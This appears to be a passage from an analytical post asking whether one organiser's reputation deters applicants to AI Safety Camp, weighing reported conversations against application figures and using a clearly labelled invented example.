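Habryka also believed that Ellen's reputation kept people from joining. In the January 2025 discussion, Habryka reported at least three or four conversations in which people who were considering the camp, or discussing someone who was, had serious doubts about it because of Ellen. Habryka would also advise people not to take part because of Ellen, and expected almost any well-informed acquaintance to count Ellen among their top three considerations.

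Linsefors would have been surprised if many people were avoiding the camp because of Ellen. AI Safety Camp received 405 applications for its 10th edition, 65% more than for the previous one. The number of projects grew by only 19%, so applications per project rose from about 9 to almost 13. People applied in late 2024, well after Ellen's writing on uncontrollability had drawn criticism.

Neither the conversations nor the total settles the question. Habryka did not say whether the people with doubts had decided against applying, and four people would be only 1% of 405. But Habryka can't have heard every such conversation. The people who discuss the camp with Habryka, however, are probably more likely than most to know about the dispute and share Habryka's view of it.

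The total could have risen even if the camp was losing its best applicants, because interest in AI safety was growing. The following example uses the camp's totals but invents everything else. Suppose the 9th edition had 25 strong applicants and 220 others, and that interest then doubled. Now suppose Ellen's reputation deterred 60% of the strong applicants and 12.5% of the others:

| Applicants | 9th edition | 10th edition, nobody deterred | 10th edition, some deterred |
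|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 25 | 50 | 20 |
| Other | 220 | 440 | 385 |
| Total | 245 | 490 | 405 |

The total still rises by 65%, but the number of strong applicants falls by a fifth. The same 405 applications could also have included 60 strong applicants, which would be a large improvement. The published figure is consistent with both cases. It also may not be a count of people, since one person could apply to several projects.

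If Habryka is right that well-informed people are the most likely to stay away, newcomers would be the least affected, since many have never heard of Ellen or the argument about control. This would fit both Habryka's conversations and the rise in applications, but teams would have fewer members who could question a weak premise.

Reputation might matter more to project leads than to team members, because a lead's name appears beside the project. A commenter passed on a colleague's warning that a programme trying to attract well-known leads is "only as strong as your weakest project". Linsefors replied that the camp wasn't trying to attract well-known leads, and Bushnaq described it as designed to work without established mentors. The camp may lose some experienced leads because of its openness, but it has chosen to rely on them less.

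One commenter asked whether people who were hesitant about the camp feared for their own reputation or expected Ellen to make the camp a bad experience. If they expected a bad experience, the camp could tell applicants to research projects how little contact they would have with Ellen. This would not help people who were worried about having the camp's name on their CV.

AI Safety Camp does not appear to have published how many people applied to join teams in the 11th or 12th edition. The 11th had fewer projects than the 10th, but the organisers had hoped to host 40 if they could raise enough money, so the drop isn't a sign of falling demand.

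Application totals for these editions would be useful but hard to interpret. The 11th edition did not guarantee stipends, which may have discouraged some applicants whatever they thought of Ellen, and the Stop AI incident came too late to affect many of that edition's applications. The 12th edition was the first for which people had a full year to learn about the camp's link to Stop AI before applying.

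The camp could learn more by counting the applicants who had done research before and the people who turned down a place. People who avoid the camp will not answer its surveys, but MATS or SPAR could ask their own applicants whether they had considered AI Safety Camp and, if they decided against it, why.
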